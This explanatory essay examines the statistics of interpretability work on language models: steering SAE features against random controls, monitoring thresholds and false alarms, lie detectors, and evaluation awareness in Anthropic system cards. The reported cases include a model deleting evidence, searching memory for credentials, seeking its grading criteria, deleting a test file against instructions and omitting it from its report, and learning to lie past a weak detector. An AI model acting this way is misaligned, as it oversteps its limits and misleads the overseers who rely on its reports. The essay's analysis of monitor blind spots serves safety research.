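Anthropic has tested safety features against random ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often writes that a situation looks like a test, so it may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports an experiment that suppressed 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. For example, researchers subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on the same sentence with "fictional" in place of "real".

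The main test consisted of 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself.

| | Says it is being tested | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unmodified | over 80% | 0% |
| With one of the 14 directions suppressed | less often in every case | 0% to about 9% |
| With one of ten random SAE features suppressed | a smaller reduction | 0% |

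The random features matched the ten chosen SAE features in strength, and none of them caused any misbehaviour. This is good evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave, but weaker evidence about each chosen feature. A single feature that has a stronger effect than all ten random ones has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. To reach 5% after correcting for 14 directions, the researchers would have needed 279 random features. Even if a quarter of all features caused some misbehaviour when suppressed, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten random ones did.

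The evidence is stronger for the chosen features as a group. Suppose five of the ten chosen features had caused misbehaviour and none of the ten random ones had. If the two groups were really alike, all five would fall in the chosen group only 1.6% of the time. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effects they could without garbling the text. They used the same strength for the random features, but the effect is probably close to the largest that suppression can produce.

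Suppression led to misbehaviour in at most a few of the 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and in none of those about financial crime. In longer simulated conversations, however, the strongest effects were again much larger than those of random features.

It is uncertain whether these features represent awareness of being tested. The feature "Fake or suspicious content" promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", so suppressing it might lead the model to delete the evidence because it no longer notices the fraud. Anthropic thinks a related possibility, that the directions mix awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, is unlikely because neither the features' examples nor the paired prompts mention good or bad conduct. That argument is reasonable for features about fantasy and dreams, but less so for one about fraud. In one transcript where the model misbehaved under suppression,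 it also stopped reasoning aloud about its choice, and the researchers acknowledge that they may simply have impaired its reasoning.

In 1,000 answers that an earlier version of the model gave without any intervention on its features, the four features that had become more active during training predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. So steering with a feature can have a clear effect even if the feature explains little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

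The control could still be better, because most random features from a large dictionary are unrelated to the scenarios. The features whose activation had risen most during training also included some for colons in data files and for fragments of words. Suppressing those would be a stricter comparison, because they were active on the same prompts. In a later study of this kind, Anthropic built its control directions from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

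### When both directions have the same effect

That later study is part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners. An early version of the model sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one case, it lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the episode.

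The researchers reran the episode many times while steering with this feature. Suppressing it made the model search for credentials less often, as expected if the feature drives risky behaviour, but so did strengthening it. When the feature was suppressed, the model carried on by ordinary means, apparently without considering the search, whereas strengthening it made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse.

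A label based on only one of these tests would have been misleading, even though both effects were real. A researcher could have reported that the feature causes credential theft after only suppressing it, or that it prevents the theft after only strengthening it.

A gradient might have missed the feature altogether. For moderate steering strengths *s*, the rate of a behaviour is roughly

rate(s) ≈ rate(0) + a × s + b × s²

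The gradient gives only *a*, the slope at zero. If steering in either direction lowers the rate, *b* is negative and *a* may be close to zero, so a gradient-based search would rank the feature low even though steering with it has a large effect.

Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. On this account, raising the feature slightly would make the model consider the action, and raising it further would make it refuse. In some other episodes, misbehaviour did increase at moderate steering strengths and then decrease at higher ones. The researchers also compared the feature with directions for emotions, and the ten most similar were all for intense, unpleasant emotions such as disgust and rage. The cosine similarity was low, at 0.13 for the top three, although unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would typically score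 only 0.01 or 0.02.

The explanation is plausible, but it fits almost any result because it allows an increase, a decrease, or one followed by the other, depending on the steering strength. A researcher who tests ten strengths can nearly always find one that supports the label, so each strength counts as a trial. Predicting the pattern for a new feature and then checking it on new episodes would be more convincing.

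Strengthening and weakening the feature may both have reduced the hunting for credentials simply because it takes several steps, which any disturbance might interrupt. The refusals are evidence against this explanation, because they increased only when the researchers strengthened the feature, and they appeared well before the text became incoherent. Steering the same episode with random features in both directions would be an easy way to settle the question. The published result covers a single episode, so it does not show how common such features are.

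The same study tested how steering along many directions affected destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Directions for calm emotions increased these actions, and directions for frustration or paranoia reduced them. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested afterwards that negative emotions make the model stop and think. They then looked at unsteered transcripts and found that the calm directions were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless ones. This second result is better evidence than more steering effects would have been, because it could have contradicted the first.

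The effects of individual features also often changed during training. A feature that passes a steering test on one version of a model therefore needs retesting on the next, even if its label and strongest examples stay the same.

### Testing deception labels against random features

Deception-labeled features also need to be compared with random features. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered with more than 100 deception-labeled features and reported three cases in which steering affected lying. Even if 100 unrelated features had produced no such cases, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.12. With five cases instead of three, the p-value would be 0.03.

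A fair test could work like this:

1. Take 100 features with deception labels and 100 others that are about equally active on the same prompts.
2. Set the steering strength for each feature by how coherent the text remains, without looking at whether the model lies.
3. Strengthen and suppress every feature, both on prompts where the model usually lies and on prompts where it usually tells the truth.
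4. Have someone who doesn't know the labels grade each answer as a lie, an honest answer, a refusal or nonsense.
5. Compare the two groups by shuffling the labels among the features, and use e-BH to decide which individual features to report.

The prompts with honest answers help catch features that merely make the model contradict itself, since these would turn truths into lies as well as lies into truths. Grading refusals separately matters because, as the Mythos Preview experiment illustrates, a model that refuses to answer has stopped lying without becoming more honest. Steering 200 features in two directions makes 400 tests, so a single discovery at the 5% level needs an e-value of 8,000. If steering with a feature changed the model's answer in the predicted direction on 80% of prompts, about 47 prompts would be enough to reach that value.

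## Detection thresholds when features are used to monitor a model

Even a feature that passes a steering test gives only a number for each token. To use it as an alarm, a researcher has to choose how high that number must be before someone reads the transcript. Astronomers set a similar threshold when they use a program to list the stars and galaxies in an image.

### How astronomers choose a threshold

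Miller and colleagues (2001), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Astrophysical Data Analysis*, describe a typical test for a single pixel:

signal = (photon count − estimated background) / standard deviation of the background

A source-detection program counts an image pixel as part of a source if its signal exceeds a threshold, such as three sigma. A higher threshold admits less background but misses more faint sources. Completeness is the share of real sources that the program finds, and purity is the share of its finds that are real.

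| Threshold | Background pixels found | Source pixels found | Completeness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sigma | 1,347 | 1,683 | 84% | 56% |
| Four sigma | 32 | 1,000 | 50% | 97% |
| Five sigma | 0.3 | 317 | 16% | 99.9% |

*A new source detection algorithm using FDR* compares three ways to set the threshold. The first allows no false pixels, but astronomers rarely use it because they would find very few real sources. The second limits false pixels to a small share of the whole image, but many of the detections may still be false. If 2,000 pixels pass the threshold and 1,000 of them are background, half of the detections are false. The third limits the share of false pixels among the detections, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does.

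In the example above, limiting false detections to 5% of all detections requires a threshold of about 3.85 sigma, which gives a completeness of 56%. If the image had only 20 source pixels instead of 2,000, the same limit would require about 5.1 sigma, and completeness would fall to 13%. The right threshold therefore depends on how common real sources are. Serious misbehaviour by a well-trained language model should be rare, so monitoring for it resembles searching the image with only 20 source pixels.

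### How Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used SAE features to watch for problems while it trained Claude Mythos Preview, and described the method in the model's system card in April 2026. The SAE covered a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The monitoring had six steps:

1. Researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly.
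2. An automated system wrote contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts, and the researchers used the pairs to identify matching features. They added other features that had stood out in individual transcripts.
3. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
4. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
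5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason. For example, the model might have been reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
6. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

A percentile threshold suits SAE features better than one set in standard deviations, because their activations do not follow a bell curve. Removing clusters of fiction also deals with features that respond to deception only as a topic, which raising the threshold would not do. But a real case of deception may be in one of those clusters and be removed too.

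The monitor found some real problems. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" flagged an episode in which Claude searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work, and eventually found them. Claude was not manipulating anyone at that point, so the label was only loosely accurate, but the researchers had good reason to read the transcript. An inaccurate label does less harm in monitoring than in a scientific claim, as long as the feature responds to things worth checking.

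In another episode, a bug had left Claude without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active while it considered this. Anthropic considered the flag useful because training on such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions, although the solution was valid and the flag could be called a false alarm. Researchers have to decide which of these cases count as real detections before they can measure purity.

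Anthropic says these are a few of many examples. It gives the percentile but not the number of features, the contents of the calibration set, or how many transcripts it sampled and flagged. It also doesn't report how many flags were worth reading or how many problems the monitor missed, so purity and completeness are both unknown.

The system card describes one gap in the SAE. Claude deleted a test file after being told not to modify the tests, and did not mention the deletion in its report. A separate method that translates activations into words suggested that Claude was thinking about a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this. They suspect that the dictionary was too small to include one. Lowering the threshold can't help if the dictionary has no feature for the concept. The monitor might still have flagged this transcript, because a feature for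 knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion.

### How false alarms add up

If the calibration set resembles ordinary transcripts, each feature will flag about 1% of them. By the Šidák formula, ten independent features would together flag about 10% of ordinary transcripts, 50 would flag about 40%, and 100 would flag 63%. Features for related concepts, such as secrecy and deception, will often flag the same transcripts, so the real shares would be lower. Anthropic's readers can't tell how much lower without knowing how many features there are and how much they overlap.

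A Bonferroni correction for 50 features would raise each feature's threshold to the 99.98th percentile. Only one calibration transcript in 5,000 exceeds that level, so researchers would need tens of thousands of transcripts to estimate the threshold accurately. They could instead adapt the permutation test on the largest statistic. For every calibration transcript, they would rank each feature's maximum against that feature's maximums on the other transcripts and keep the highest rank. If they then flag only transcripts whose highest rank falls in the top 1% of these highest ranks, the features together will flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, however much the features overlap. Either correction also lowers completeness.

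Long transcripts cause more false alarms because a feature has more tokens on which to reach a high value. A transcript ten times as long as those in the calibration set has roughly ten times as many chances to exceed the threshold, which raises the false-alarm rate for one feature from 1% to nearly 10%. Transcripts of AI agents vary greatly in length, so researchers should compare each one with calibration transcripts of similar length.

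The false-alarm rate is also less certain when the calibration set is small. With 1,000 transcripts, the 99th percentile depends on the ten highest values, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 100 transcripts and the highest value as the threshold, it could be from almost zero to 3.6%.

If a feature is active in fewer than 1% of calibration transcripts, a threshold set at its 99th percentile is zero, so any activation raises a flag. Such a feature produces few flags, but many of them may come from weak activations, which tend to fit a feature's label worse than strong ones.

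### When bad transcripts are rare

A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee that most flags are real. If a share *f* of transcripts is bad, the monitor catches a share *c* of these, and it flags a share *a* of the others, then

purity = (f × c) / (f × c + (1 − f) × a)

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains real deception, and the monitor catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million transcripts, it would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so less than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000. Kepler's planet search used a high detection threshold for a similar reason.

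Filtering the flagged transcripts can greatly raise purity, the share that are real cases. If the filter removes 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the real cases, people have to read 181 transcripts, of which 81 are real. Most of the purity then comes from the filter, so its error rates matter at least as much as the threshold. If the monitor used 50 independent features, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the same filter would pass on nearly 4,000 false alarms instead of 100.

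Researchers can measure purity by reading a sample of flagged transcripts, but measuring completeness is harder. In this example, the monitor misses ten bad transcripts among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Someone would have to read about 300,000 of these to have a 95% chance of finding one. A much more practical method is to plant deceptive transcripts, as the Kepler team did with artificial transits, and count how many reach the human readers.

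### Evaluation awareness in ordinary work

Anthropic measured how often one internal signal appears in ordinary use, to learn how often Mythos Preview behaves as if it suspects a test without writing that it does. The researchers used the method that translates activations into words, rather than SAE features or an activation threshold. They applied it to the token that marks the start of each of the model's turns, and graded the generated descriptions for signs that the model thought it was in a test.

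The researchers compared 465 ordinary coding sessions inside the company with audits, in which another AI puts Claude in invented situations. They first removed audits that mentioned testing.

| | Coding sessions | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with signs of awareness | 7 of about 2,700 (0.3%) | 7.6% |
| Spoken or unspoken | All unspoken | Mostly unspoken |
| Ambiguous turns | Not given | 9.4% |

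If all seven coding turns were false alarms and the audits had the same false-alarm rate, only about 3% of the positive audit turns would be false alarms. But Anthropic warns that spurious signs could be more common when real work involves higher stakes, as many audits do. If they were ten times as common, about a third of the positive audit turns would be false alarms. Ordinary sessions with equally high stakes would give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate in audits.

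The descriptions can also invent details. Anthropic trusts a concept more when it appears in the descriptions of several tokens, but this measurement used only one token per turn.

As a second check, the researchers built a probe from the difference between activations on prompts that mention a test and on similar prompts that don't. They found it noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the descriptions. They published four examples that the descriptions flagged and the probe ranked in its top 5%. Even if the two methods were unrelated, 50 of every 1,000 turns flagged by the descriptions would be in the probe's top 5%, so the four examples are weak evidence that the methods detect the same thing.

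### What later system cards changed

In May 2026, Anthropic kept the 99th-percentile method for Claude Opus 4.8 and again published no error rates for the method. It also tried starting from transcripts that were already suspicious. An AI investigator received these transcripts with the activations of every SAE feature and looked for activations that did not fit the model's stated reasoning. In one case, a feature for missing attachments was active while the model described an image that nobody had attached. In another, a feature for "not legitimate" was active when the model gave up a correct claim because the user had objected.

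The same system card reports unspoken thoughts about a grader in about 5% of training episodes where the prompt did not mention grading. The estimate comes from generated descriptions of 50 random tokens per episode. If one suspicious description was enough to count an episode, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 descriptions would produce about the same figure even if the model never thought about graders. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the signal is real, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates. The true rate could also be higher, because 50 tokens are a small part of an episode.

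A comparison of different kinds of task is more convincing. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's results for its next models. Mythos 5 showed grader awareness 24% of the time when the grader was at high risk of being exploited and 3% when the risk was low. If the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, false alarms could account for at most 3 percentage points of either figure. Text about scores and tests could still explain part of the difference if the high-risk tasks contained more of it. The SAEs again missed this awareness.

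By July 2026, according to the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic was giving its investigator generated descriptions instead of SAE features, again for transcripts that other monitors had flagged for the model's behaviour. Real cases are much more common among flagged transcripts. If one in 20 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad transcripts with a 1% false-alarm rate, then 83% of the transcripts it flags are bad, compared with less than 1% in the earlier example. But this approach can't find deception in transcripts that look innocent, and finding it there was a main reason to monitor activations.

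### A lie detector with 1,598 features

A monitor can also combine many features into one score, so it needs only one threshold. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) built a lie detector from 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". It trained a linear classifier on each feature's maximum, minimum and mean activation over a response. For comparison, it trained another classifier directly on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

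Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an assistant learns from its instructions that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. An executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. Llama read these answers, which other language models had written, rather than generating its own.

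Lowering the threshold raises both the share of lies caught and the false-alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other. The area under the curve is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The area was 0.903 for the SAE detector and 0.993 for the one using ordinary activations. The SAE detector also did worse with only 300 training examples, even though preselected features should help most when training data is scarce.

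A monitor for rare events needs a very low false-alarm rate, and an area of 0.903 is a poor guide to how a detector performs at such a rate. The detector using ordinary activations caught about 90% of lies with 1% false alarms, but needed a false-alarm rate above 10% to catch more than 99%. Cundy and Gleave do not report these figures for the SAE detector, but we can estimate them by assuming that the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. For ordinary activations, this method gives results close to the reported ones.

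| Estimated from the area under the curve | Ordinary activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught with 1% false alarms | 87% | 31% |
| False alarms when catching 99% of lies | 13% | 69% |

If one response in 10,000 were a lie, an SAE detector set to catch 99% of lies would flag nearly 7,000 honest responses for every lie it caught. This estimate is rough, but even several times fewer would be too many false alarms.

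The result also does not show that the 1,598 labels are right. With so many inputs, a classifier might do nearly as well on randomly chosen features, and that comparison is missing. The SAE detector's lower score does not show that SAEs lose information about lying either, since the useful features may have had other labels.

A detector like this also needs many examples of real lies. Cundy and Gleave point out that if a share *f* of responses are lies, people must check about *n*/*f* responses to collect *n* lies. They used roughly 3,000 lies for training, which took about 6,000 checks because half of their responses were lies. If only one response in 10,000 were a lie, collecting that many would take 30 million checks. Artificial pairs of texts, like those Anthropic used to choose its features, don't require these checks but may differ from real lies.

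### Testing on other kinds of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai did not have to choose features by label, because they gave classifiers all 131,072 features of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 27B. They compared these classifiers with ones trained on the model's ordinary activations. They trained both kinds on 1,000 examples from DolusChat and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for the simplest classifier.

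| Kind of lie | Ordinary activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading a user about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing false answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE features performed about as well as ordinary activations, mainly because neither worked well. In the last row, an honest answer scored as more deceptive than a lie about two thirds of the time. A monitor built on either classifier would have flagged honest answers before lies, whatever threshold it used.

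The table from Moustafa and colleagues offers little support for their suggestion that SAE features may help in harmful contexts. They tried seven kinds of classifier on each of the four tests, and the SAE features scored lower in 17 of the 28 comparisons, higher in six and the same in five. On the two tests with harmful contexts, the features scored higher in only two of 14 comparisons, by 0.01 each time. The researchers did not test these differences for significance or measure performance at very low false-alarm rates.

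The activations contained some useful information about these lies. When the researchers asked the model whether its last answer had been deceptive, and trained a new classifier on part of each test set, the areas ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 with both kinds of input. Part of the failure was therefore in transferring from one kind of lie to another. A monitor's threshold that works well on one dataset may be useless for lies its designers did not anticipate.

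### Are false alarms a price worth paying?

The best argument for using a monitor with many false alarms is that people read the flagged transcripts before anyone acts on them. In the earlier example, they would read about 112 transcripts for each real case. At five minutes each, that takes about nine hours, which is little time to spend finding deception in a model that millions of people will use. If missing a real case is 10,000 times as bad as having to read a transcript, it makes sense to read any transcript with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being a real case.

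Missed lies can be especially harmful if the monitor influences training. Cundy and Gleave trained models with rewards of 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. In one run, the detector caught 95% of lies, and the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. In another, the detector caught 57%, and the model lied in 93%. With the weaker detector, lies were rewarded often enough for the model to learn to tell ones that the detector missed. A strict threshold, chosen to reduce how much people have to read, could therefore make a model more deceptive. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview directly on feature activations, although it sometimes corrected training problems that the monitor had revealed.

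Anthropic also accepted many false alarms in the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5, which detect misuse by people rather than deception by the model. Mowshowitz estimates that they flag about 5% of ordinary queries, and he thinks it is reasonable to prioritize avoiding misses. But each false alarm sends the user to a weaker model, and after complaints Anthropic said it would make the biology and cybersecurity classifiers less sensitive. False alarms do more harm when they trigger an automatic response than when they only give a reader more to review.

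The defence works only if the monitor misses few real cases, and Anthropic has not published a miss rate for its SAE features. It also applies only to finding cases, not to counting them. Suppose the false-alarm rate in the earlier example rises from 1% to 1.1% because transcripts have become slightly longer. The monitor then raises 1,000 extra flags per million transcripts, more than ten times the number of real cases it catches. On a chart of flags over time, the model would seem to be becoming more deceptive.
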